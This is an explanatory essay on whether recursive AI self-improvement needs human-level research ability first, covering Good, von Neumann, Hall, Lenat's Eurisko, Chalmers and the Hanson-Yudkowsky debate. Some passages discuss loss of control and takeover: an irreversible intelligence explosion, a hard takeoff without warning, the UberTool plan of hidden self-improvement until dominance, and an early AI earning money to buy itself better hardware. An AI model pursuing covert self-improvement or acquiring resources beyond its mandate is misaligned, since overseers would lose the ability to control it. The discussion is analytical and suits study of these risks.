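# Does Faster Research Have to Wait for Superhuman AI? The Chicken-and-Egg Argument about Recursive Self-Improvement

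## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. People may still do part of the work. Some researchers expect this process to end in an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability that feeds on itself. The chicken-and-egg argument is a doubt about how the process could begin. Faster research seems to require machines that can do research as well as people can, but people must first invent those machines, working at ordinary human speed.

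Written out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. The supply of human ideas limits the speed of research.
2. Only a machine with at least human research ability can lift that limit.
3. No such machine exists.
4. Building one is itself research, so the supply of human ideas limits that work too.

The conclusion is that research cannot speed itself up until people have built the machine at human pace.

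The numbered form is a reconstruction, since no single text sets out the whole argument. The closest published statement is a remark in computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He reports that some critics think self-improvement needs "hyperhuman capability" to "get the ball rolling", and calls this a kind of "Catch 22". Premise 2 requires only human-level capability. J. Storrs Hall, in *Self-improving AI* (2007), put the threshold at a community of AIs with the ability of research scientists.

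The word "lift" in premise 2 has two possible meanings, which are easy to confuse and lead to different conclusions. If it means removing the limit altogether, a lesser machine might still ease the limit, and research could speed up somewhat before the human-level machine arrives. If it means easing the limit at all, nothing short of the human-level machine makes any difference.

The strong conclusion is that research does not accelerate at all before superhuman AI exists. The weak conclusion is that acceleration does not become self-sustaining before then, where "self-sustaining" means that AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing hardware. Unlike the strong conclusion, the weak one allows for an assisted speed-up, in which AI or other tools make research faster but the acceleration would stop if outside inputs stopped growing.

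Suppose a laboratory gets ten useful results a year, and AI assistants well below human research ability raise that to twenty. The strong conclusion is false for that laboratory, but the rate may not keep rising. If next year's assistants are better only because the laboratory bought more computers and hired more people, the rate levels off once the buying and hiring level off, and the laboratory has had an assisted speed-up. If instead twenty results a year are enough to produce assistants that make forty possible with the same staff and machines, and forty are enough to reach eighty, the acceleration sustains itself.

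One solid measurement of a faster laboratory is enough to refute the strong conclusion, but even many such measurements might not refute the weak one, because a rise in speed does not by itself show what sustains it. This difference matters in practice because people already use AI more and more in AI research, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes at the outset.

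### Good's machine, and how it arrives

Most discussion of the intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote Good, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) included it in *The Coming Technological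 Singularity*.

Good's reasoning begins once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. From then on machines do the designing, and the speed of human thought plays no further part in the argument. He also wrote that to design the first such machine, people need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and in much of the paper he tries to supply that understanding with a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". This division of labour is consistent with the chicken-and-egg argument but does not imply it, because nothing in the passage excludes a long series of lesser machines, each of some help in designing the next, between the computers of 1965 and the first ultraintelligent one.

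Good had come closer to premise 2 a few years earlier, in a lecture at an IBM laboratory. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to start designing a better one. At that point, he thought, an "explosion" would clearly occur. He also thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". This is a threshold claim, in which machines contribute little until they reach roughly the critical size and then take over the problems of science and technology.

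Current versions of the idea use a narrower test than surpassing people at everything. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that could fully automate every task in AI research and development, and so replace any researcher or engineer who works remotely for a leading AI company. Some researchers argue that such systems would set off the feedback loop. A system could pass this test and still be poor at many other things people do. Such a system is close to the machine in premise 2, with AI research as its field.

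### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Most software that improves with use does not improve recursively. Yampolskiy's criterion is that a recursively self-improving system also "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory for a computer does not meet this criterion, because it makes the computer faster but no better at improving itself. Engineering a new and faster type of memory could meet it. Applying a program to itself is not enough either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then works on its own source code. The first pass might improve it by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more passes it can improve no further.

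Yampolskiy also separates direct recursive self-improvement, where the system makes all the modifications itself, from indirect kinds, such as a human scientist and an AI program working as a team. In 2015, he saw ordinary computer science, in which people use steadily better software tools to build better AI, as a limited version of this teamwork. He hesitated to call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves don't change.

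The choice of definition alone can settle the dispute. If only direct self-improvement counts, premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because a system that does all the work of making its successor must already have considerable research ability. The wider definition at the start of this section lets people do some of the work, so how much a weaker system can add becomes a factual question.

### The meanings of "singularity"

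Writers on this subject often call the intelligence explosion, or something near it, the singularity. The word has so many senses that it needs pinning down. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine in the literature:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- **Self-improving technology:** better technology allows faster development of new and better technology.
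- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop. Sandberg credits this sense to Good.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** technology produces minds smarter than human ones.
- **Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge.
- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example one in which artificial minds succeed humanity.
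- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes.
- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time. Few people, if any, find this plausible.

Sandberg groups the main uses under three heads: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

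Vinge's essay, which made the term "singularity" popular, draws on more than one of these senses. Vinge used the term for the creation, through technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He chose it because he thought existing models of the world would fail at that point and "a new reality" would take over. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

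Here "singularity" means, more narrowly, the point at which computing can substitute for human idea generation, so that running more computers produces more ideas. The roboticist Hans Moravec put a related idea into equations. This definition is not on Sandberg's list. The closest entries there are self-improving technology and the intelligence explosion, but it differs from both, and from Vinge's definition. It requires only machines that produce ideas as well as people do, and progress afterwards could either run away or merely go faster. The chicken-and-egg argument is that research cannot speed itself up before the singularity, and that people must get there unaided.

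Mathematicians use "singularity" differently, to mean a point where a curve rises to infinity at a finite date. Sandberg complains that the shared name has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and then to dismiss the subject as unphysical. An explosion does not require growth to become infinite, and Forethought's 2026 paper draws attention to a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote. For example, if a quantity grows as 2 to the power *t*², where *t* is time, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the quantity is finite on every date.

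### Four stages of a research project

"Research ability" in premise 2 covers several kinds of work: having an idea, judging whether it is worth pursuing, carrying it out, and testing the result. A machine could be good at one of these and very bad at another. All four stages are visible in Good's 1959 lecture, which discusses a famous project that was still under way, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

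Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would form its own concepts. It would tell squares from circles, for example, without precise programming and without its builders first working out what distinguishes the two. A mosaic of sensory points would feed a set of "association units" through random connections, and those units would feed response units. When the machine gave a satisfactory response, the experimenter would send back a signal that strengthened the units that had produced it.

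Rosenblatt tried to judge the design mathematically, by looking for theorems that such networks tend towards states in which they usefully separate classes of stimuli. The attempt went badly, and at a symposium in late 1958 he said that his new mathematical work superseded the old but that it too was incorrect. Good concluded that the designs would have to be judged largely by experiments, which as far as he knew nobody had properly reported.

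To carry out the idea, researchers had to build a perceptron or simulate one on a computer, then train it on many examples. They tested it by showing it shapes and checking whether it sorted them correctly. Good also had little information about the results. A perceptron seemed able to distinguish shapes in the left half of the mosaic from shapes in the right half, and there was a rumour that it could distinguish squares from circles.

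Work at one stage can save work at another. Good remarked that leaving everything to simulation might require a very large amount of experimentation, and that correct theory would reduce it considerably. Conversely, someone who needs few resources to test an idea can be less selective about which ideas to try.

According to Premise 1, a shortage of ideas limits research. Idea generation here means producing new hypotheses, methods or designs that prove useful. Usefulness is part of the definition because a random-number generator could produce a million wiring diagrams for perceptrons in an afternoon without ending the shortage. Carrying out and testing ideas are separate steps, although both are often needed to find out whether an idea is useful.

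### Why the threshold matters for risk

If the strong conclusion is right, progress looks ordinary until the day the machine works, so the pace of research gives no warning. Vinge similarly wrote that the event that sets off the runaway would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who might protest that they "were just tweaking some parameters". He also thought that teams of people and computers were a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. People would be part of that build-up from the start, so they would have more chance of noticing it.

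*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, draws a similar distinction between AI gradually surpassing people, one capability after another, and an explosion that starts at a discrete point. On this account, the discrete point is more dangerous because if people lose control of AI systems at that point, they cannot regain it.

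A gradual start would not guarantee a comfortable pace later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. According to the paper, society would then face a rapid succession of important, hard-to-reverse decisions, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or autocracies that AI makes possible. Institutions that need years to pass a law would have trouble keeping up, even if they had foreseen these decisions.

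Good reasoned that if no machine is much use until it is close to his critical size, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many will be very short. He thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence on the general-purpose computers of his day, because this would lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt". The weak conclusion allows for such a period, in which machines that still fell short of human ability would speed up research, and anyone who measured its speed could see the change.

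## How capable a machine must be before it can improve itself

Premise 2 of the chicken-and-egg argument sets the threshold for self-improvement at human research ability. People were arguing about such thresholds before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, and one of the first arguments concerned machines much simpler than a scientist.

### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined an automaton, a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules, floating in a large container of spare parts. It picks up parts and joins them into other automata. He wanted to know whether it could make something more complicated than itself, and noticed that people find two opposite answers obvious, depending on what they have in mind.

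Whether people think a machine can build something more complicated than itself depends on whether they think of factories or living things. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another machine also needs a complete description of it and instructions for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But today's organisms descend from ancestors so much simpler that they could not have contained a description of their descendants.

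Von Neumann reconciled the two by proposing a critical size. Automata below this size make only simpler automata, but above it the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, and each automaton makes others that are more complex and can do more. Von Neumann guessed that with a dozen or two kinds of simple parts, the critical size would be in the millions of parts. He also said that the idea would stay vague until someone correctly defined complication, by which he meant the difficulty of what an object can do, not how intricate the object is.

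Hall writes that von Neumann studied self-replication because he was looking for machines that could improve without limit. Von Neumann's idea of a critical size gives premise 2 some support, because it makes it plausible that very simple machines can never improve themselves, but it gives no reason to put the threshold at human research ability. His own example of an explosive process is the history of life, which began with organisms that had no intelligence. That process had an enormous amount of time, which is a real difference from research, but one of speed.

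### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, the view that no machine could go on improving itself without limit had a fairly strong following among AI researchers and cognitive scientists, who called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Researchers had spent decades building learning systems that were supposed to keep improving themselves, and every one had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall agreed that the skeptics were right about many particular machines, and his paper is about whether they were right about all possible machines.

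Hall used the word "universality" for the level of capability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit. This is a stronger condition than human-level intelligence, because people might build a machine that is their equal, and that machine might build another, without either people or machine being able to build anything more capable. Universality is also different from speed. Hall extrapolated from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, and estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on hardware of the same cost would work a thousand times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes, yet there might be a fixed limit to what it could ever learn. A machine with such a limit would not have universality, but it would still speed up research enormously.

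Hall gives three arguments against universality. The argument from animals is that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Every animal is limited in the concepts it can form, and people may be too, since they learn rapidly in childhood, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Nobody has seen a human mind go into runaway self-improvement.

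The argument from experience rests on the history of AI. Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. Researchers then built many programs meant to learn as people do. Those that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Automatic programming, the attempt to have programs write code, was a strong subfield for 25 years but had largely disappeared by the time Hall wrote.

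The argument from inductive bias is more theoretical. An inductive bias is a learner's built-in leaning towards some kinds of pattern over others, and nothing can learn without one. A strong bias makes learning fast, but makes the learner narrow and more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. If so, any learner fast enough to be useful has limited generality.

Hall replies mainly by comparing a single scientist with the scientific community. A scientist stores long-term memories slowly, probably has a limit on total memory, and eventually dies. The community has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. The comparison also partly answers the argument from inductive bias. One person can be stuck with the wrong bias for a whole career, but a community has members with many different biases, one of which will eventually fit the facts. Hall's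 example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community does.

Hall also doubted the dictum because of evolution. Each structure that evolution builds enlarges the space it has to search next, and the programs that stalled had the same problem. If this problem always stopped progress, evolution would have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so some technique must exist that keeps the search manageable as complexity grows.

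He concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it, though he thought the average individual might fall just short. He estimated that research scientists need an IQ of about 140, and suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, whereas one at 140 or 200 might take off. He therefore set the threshold at a community of AIs with the ability of research scientists, and saw no scope for unlimited feedback below it.

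The number is rough because, as Hall noted, IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. More importantly, his threshold is for "unlimited" feedback, which can go on forever, so it supports only the weak conclusion, about self-sustaining acceleration. It still allows for limited feedback from less capable machines, which the strong conclusion rules out.

Hall may have raised the threshold a year later. Yampolskiy cites Hall's "Engineering Utopia" (2008) for the "Catch 22" in which self-improvement needs more than human capability to get started. The programme of AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence, lists the paper under a workshop on the field's social and ethical implications. "Hyperhuman" is a higher threshold than "research scientist", but the two positions may be closer than they seem, because a community of research scientists is already more capable than any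 one person.

### Why AM and Eurisko ran out of steam

As proof of the bootstrap fallacy, people most often cited AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic, since the programs came closer than any others to the kind of learning that researchers wanted.

AM, a 1976 program, looked for new mathematical concepts. It stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. For example, changing the code for multiplication so that both inputs must be the same number produces the concept of squaring. Rules of thumb, called heuristics, guided what AM tried next.

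AM worked surprisingly well, and it took Lenat some time to see why. He explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful concept. He thought AM eventually failed because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

The obvious remedy was to have AM explore heuristics as one more field, so that it would improve its own methods. This was much harder than Lenat expected. Because Lisp has no deep connection to heuristics, when the program altered the code of a good heuristic, the result was almost always useless and often worse than useless.

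Lenat's solution was a new language for writing heuristics. Each heuristic became a set of entries in dozens of labelled slots, for things like the conditions under which it applies, instead of one large lump of code. Small changes to the entries now usually produced a meaningful variant. Eurisko used this language in eight areas, including number theory and the design of naval fleets for a game and three-dimensional computer chips. Lenat reports that it found some very powerful new concepts, designs and heuristics.

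Eurisko could also change the code that controlled its own operation, which Lenat had represented inside the program for this purpose. Every such change led to bugs, which he attributed to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. So Eurisko improved some of its methods but could not improve the code that controlled how it used them.

Eurisko lost momentum even within a single run. At one point it split its list of tasks on games in two, giving the fleet-design game its own list. That list got shorter as the program ran out of things to try, and some days later the program merged it back into the list for games in general.

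Haase (1987) concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close coupling between the form of its representations and their meaning, because otherwise changes to the form are mostly noise. The coupling must also hold as the program builds new concepts from its earlier discoveries, since it will soon be working with material its designer never saw. Haase notes that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM.

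This history is good evidence that one kind of program stalls when it works alone. It is weaker evidence for a threshold at human research ability, since the record of failures would look much the same if the researchers had just not yet found the right method. After AM stalled, Lenat studied the failure, worked out why the program had succeeded in the first place, and designed a language in which its successor could go further. Working together, he and the machine got at least one step past the point where AM had stalled.

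### Can a program write a better program than itself?

Some objections are meant to apply to every program. Yampolskiy offers an informal proof that no program can deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites its own code and the new version can. The original program did the rewriting, so that step could count as part of its way of solving the problem. The original program could then solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, a system that can produce a more intelligent system must already be as capable as the system it produces.

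The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. In the first, a program can solve a problem if its present code gives the answer within the time available. In the second, it can solve the problem if any sequence of steps open to it, including years of search and a complete rewrite of itself, would eventually lead to the answer. The conclusion is true in the second sense, but it doesn't rule out self-improvement, which changes what a program can solve in the first sense. Suppose that a program needs a thousand years to schedule an airline's flights. It spends a month searching for a better algorithm, installs it, and then does the job in an hour. The program could solve the problem in the second sense all along, but in the first sense only after it installed the new algorithm.

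The proof also doesn't account for outside help. A program that runs experiments, reads papers or asks people questions can end up with code containing information that the original lacked. The same gap affects a more rigorous result that Yampolskiy reports, from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Mahoney proved that in a self-improving series of programs, algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest description that would reproduce a program) can grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the program receives nothing from outside, the millionth version can be described by giving the first version and the number one million. That number takes only about 20 bits, so a million rounds of rewriting add almost no information.

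That limit holds for a sealed program, but not for one that takes in data. Algorithmic complexity also does not measure usefulness, because it ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program could in principle play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish its first move. A program that plays well in practice is valuable because it does not need to search everything.

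Yampolskiy has another objection, which he calls the "Munchausen obstacle" after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp. A system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel, for example, cannot understand how its own brain works. Greater intelligence might not help, because a more intelligent system is also more complex, and the intelligence needed to understand it might grow faster than its actual intelligence. Even a system that fully understood itself at first might lose that understanding as it improved.

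This would be a serious problem if designing a better system required complete knowledge of the present one. The philosopher David Chalmers, answering a similar objection from the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, doubts that it does. Machine learning and artificial evolution can produce systems that work quite differently from human intelligence, so their builders do not need a complete theory of their own minds. They still need a way to tell whether the new system is better. Yampolskiy points out that a change usually improves a system in some areas and worsens it in others, and that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. This difficulty seems harder to overcome than the Munchausen obstacle, although it matters less for narrow skills that can be clearly scored, such as making a program run faster.

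### Chalmers's induction

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) makes the clearest case for repeated self-improvement. It turns Good's argument into a mathematical induction, a proof that goes from one case to the next without end.

AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, which may be human, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. The central claim is that every system in the series can create another more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If so, AI₁ can create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on until the series reaches superintelligence. Chalmers adds that each system must use its ability, which a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent.

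All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off about 21 percent above where it began.

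The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions already exclude such a series, because each step must be at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but a critic can accept the induction and still deny that real systems will keep managing steps of that size.

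McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't need one that can. He relies on an extendible method only for the short step from human-level AI to something slightly better. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods, just as people switch techniques. This reply is convincing up to a point, but it again assumes the proportionality thesis, in this case that greater intelligence brings a large enough increase in skill at finding methods.

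Chalmers does not claim to have proved the thesis. His evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in results. As an example, he compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it does not separate Turing's ability from his training or the period in which he worked. Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

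Where the series can start matters more for premise 2. Chalmers considers a possible "failure of takeoff", in which greater intelligence is possible but human beings are not clever enough to create it. He also gives a formal test for any capacity that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. If *G* is a system's level of that capacity and *G′* is the highest level in any system it could create, the system can begin the series only if *G′* is greater than *G*. The series continues if *G′* then rises at least in proportion to *G*.

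This test is not defined in terms of human ability, or even intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, criticizes perhaps the best-known form of the idea, the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement. Chalmers's version does not require general intelligence, so a system could pass the test for programming and still be very bad at most things people do.

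Chalmers accepts that the path to superintelligence could in principle begin with a system far below human level, provided that it could improve itself or design something better. He adds that humans are the clearest example of a system with this ability, and that it is not obvious that any less intelligent system has it. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers was writing, and he saw large practical obstacles to doing so.

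Turing had suggested a different way to start with a less capable machine. In 1950 he estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind directly in fifty years, if none of their work was wasted. He proposed that they write a child's mind instead and educate it. Hall estimates that the education would take less than one percent of the effort of programming the adult. A child cannot do research, so people would only have to build a machine that could acquire human research ability, not one that already had it. Turing hoped that a child's brain contains little mechanism. Yampolskiy makes the related point that if the smallest program that could begin to improve itself is very small, a brute-force search might find it.

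Estimates of the threshold therefore vary widely. Yampolskiy speculates that the minimum is about human level but allows that a less capable system might be enough. He also considers that human level might be too low, since people have access to their own genetic code and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. Premise 2 sets the threshold at one point in this range, and none of these authors has a strong argument for choosing that point over the others.

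### A threshold for machines or for teams

The test can apply to a group of people together with their software, as well as to a machine, because Chalmers's *G* and *G′* apply to any system that creates others. In his induction, AI₀ can be the human race.

This possibility matters because the chicken-and-egg argument is circular only if the threshold applies to the machine alone, so that people must work unaided until they have built a machine that can do research without them. If the threshold applies to people and machines together, people have been above it from the start, since they can already build better machines than the ones they have. A new machine then only needs to make the people designing its successor somewhat faster or better at the job. Each successor can help a little more than the last, without anyone having to invent a human-level machine researcher first.

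Hall's argument about science supports this reading, although he used it for a different purpose. He thought that an average individual might be below the level of unlimited learning but that the community was above it, so a group can have this ability even if its members lack it. He then imagined a community of machines because his subject was self-improving AI, but his reasoning doesn't require every member to be a machine or to be able to do the whole job.

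Von Neumann similarly thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying the surroundings in which it operates. Eurisko, for example, produced bugs when left alone with its own control code, but produced new heuristics when Lenat was available to redesign its language.

Yampolskiy, too, thinks it would be surprising if humans and AI working together had no advantage in designing new AI, given how well mixed teams have done at chess and at proving theorems. He also reports that Hall suggested in a 2008 paper that an early AI would do better to earn money through useful work and buy improved hardware or software than to try to improve itself, because it could not compete with an organisation like Intel at making improvements. If Hall was right, such a machine would improve by taking part in the human economy long before it could improve itself alone.

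On the narrow definition, a team building better tools does not count as self-improvement. That does not save the strong conclusion, which is about whether research gets faster, regardless of whether people or machines are responsible. The weak conclusion is more plausible, because a team may be able to keep building better machines indefinitely without doing so at an ever-increasing rate, particularly if people remain the slowest part of the work or each improvement is harder to find than the last.

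The circle could also return if machines add nothing useful to a team until they are nearly as capable as its human members. Good believed something like this in 1959. If he was right, people would work almost unaided for most of the way, and the strong conclusion would be close to true. The question is empirical, and the history of compilers and chip-design software can help answer it. Engineers used those tools to build the next generation of computers, even though the tools were far below human research ability.

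## Whether better research tools speed up the making of better tools

A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Programmers use existing compilers to build new ones, and engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous generation. If this software speeds up the making of its successors, then premise 2 is false in the stricter sense that nothing short of a human-level machine eases the limit on research at all.

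In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on how faster chips help Intel design even faster ones. Intel has hundreds of people working with computers on each processor design. When faster chips speed up those computers, the designers can run more detailed simulations, and the design software can take over more of their work.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how far such loops can go. The book collects blog posts they wrote mostly in 2008, and "foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can be circular, so that A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and each step helps a lot, the whole set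 can improve unusually fast for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

### Why a self-applied optimiser stops improving

The simplest circle is a single tool that improves itself. Yampolskiy's example is an optimiser that soon stops gaining speed when it works on its own code. He supposes that it gains 20 percent and then 3 percent, which would make it about 24 percent faster overall. Yudkowsky gives a similar hypothetical example with a single gain of 50 percent.

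To see why the gains stop, suppose the optimiser has forty methods for making code run faster. One is to find a calculation that a program repeats a million times with the same result, and have the program do it once. On the first pass, the optimiser applies all forty methods to its own code. The new version runs faster but has the same forty methods, so the second pass mostly checks for problems that the first has already fixed. It may still find a few improvements, because one change sometimes makes another possible. Soon none remain, and further passes leave the code unchanged.

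Extra speed does not help much, because the optimiser has no forty-first method to apply. Compilers have still improved over the decades because programmers think of new methods and add them. A faster compiler helps those programmers a little by shortening the wait for each test. The example partly supports premise 1, because the loop on its own stops for lack of new ideas. But a loop that includes people can continue, and in the 1960s one laboratory set out to build such a loop.

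### Engelbart's bootstrapping programme

The laboratory belonged to the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to use computers to make people better at solving complex problems. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the report that set out his plan, includes a section on what he called the "basic regenerative feature" of the research. In his diagram of the programme, solid lines mark the things that researchers would work on and dotted lines mark the things that they would work with, though a single tool could be both.

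Engelbart called this bootstrapping. He later explained that if a laboratory's output can improve the laboratory's own capability, "you plow it back". Most research teams cannot do this, because their findings don't help them do research. Finding a better way to raise cattle, for example, doesn't make a team better at research. But a team that finds a better way to write, search and share documents can immediately use it in its own work.

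In San Francisco in 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated a single system with word processing, document sharing, hypertext, version control and the computer mouse, as Landau and Clegg recount in *The Engelbart Hypothesis*. About a thousand computer professionals saw what people later called "the mother of all demos". In the early 1970s, Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

The programme's engineering was decades ahead of its time. Its success as a test of bootstrapping is harder to judge, because that depends on whether each round of tools made the next round quicker to build. Hanson's impression, for which he gives no measurements, was that the tools had not made the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

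### The UberTool argument

Hanson was interested in Engelbart because of a thought experiment he had given his readers. He had asked them to imagine that they were venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another, and proposes to spend millions on a burst of mutual improvement. It would sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself, using them to make its own tool developers more productive. It would come out of hiding only when its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

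Engelbart came closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew of, although he never suggested that his team would take over the world. He understood very early that computers were especially open to mutual improvement, he knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he had a skilled team for many years. His team still did not come close to displacing anyone. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to succeed where UberTool would fail.

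Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world, but thought this was because Engelbart's tools did not improve most of the mental work in research, which goes on in parts of the mind that people cannot observe. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text is much better than retyping it. But if Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent becomes 2 percent, because the writer still has to come up with good sentences and good arguments, and does that "in the shower".

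Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team produces little of the progress it uses. Engelbart's group, for example, depended on other companies for its chips and electricity. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to in a chain reaction. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In one of his examples, a gain of 50 percent leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent, leaving the team about 67 percent more productive than at the start. That is a large improvement, but not nearly enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

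In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant 10 percent as a generous figure for the increase in intelligence. He cared only about improvement that people could reinvest in making better tools, and most office work does not qualify. He asked whether computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and admitted that he did not know.

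The two men were arguing about whether a small group could get ahead of everyone else, and premise 2 requires much less than that. A team can fail to get ahead because everyone else has the same tools, in which case everyone may be working faster. Yudkowsky wrote that computer mice did take over the world, in "a broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. Neither man claimed that the tools had contributed nothing to the making of later tools. Even a 2 percent effect would refute the strong conclusion, though an effect that small would be of little interest.

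The exchange gives more support to the weak conclusion. If the tools do not improve the part of research that produces ideas, their gains may well shrink with each round, as the optimiser's did. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would have been different if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by one point.

### Amplifying the researcher

Vinge (2005) called raising human ability in this way "intelligence amplification". In a conference talk, he listed it as a separate path to the singularity, by which he meant greater-than-human intelligence. It might come from biological research, or be the "radical endpoint" of research on how people use computers. He noted that thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the singularity.

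Premise 2 is that only a machine with human research ability can lift the limit on ideas, but a person whose abilities had increased enough could lift it too, with no independent AI. This path would avoid the circularity, since people can start on the work with the abilities they already have. Vinge also thought this path might be safer. He contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Amplified researchers might be able to keep up with events as the runaway approached and have some control over them.

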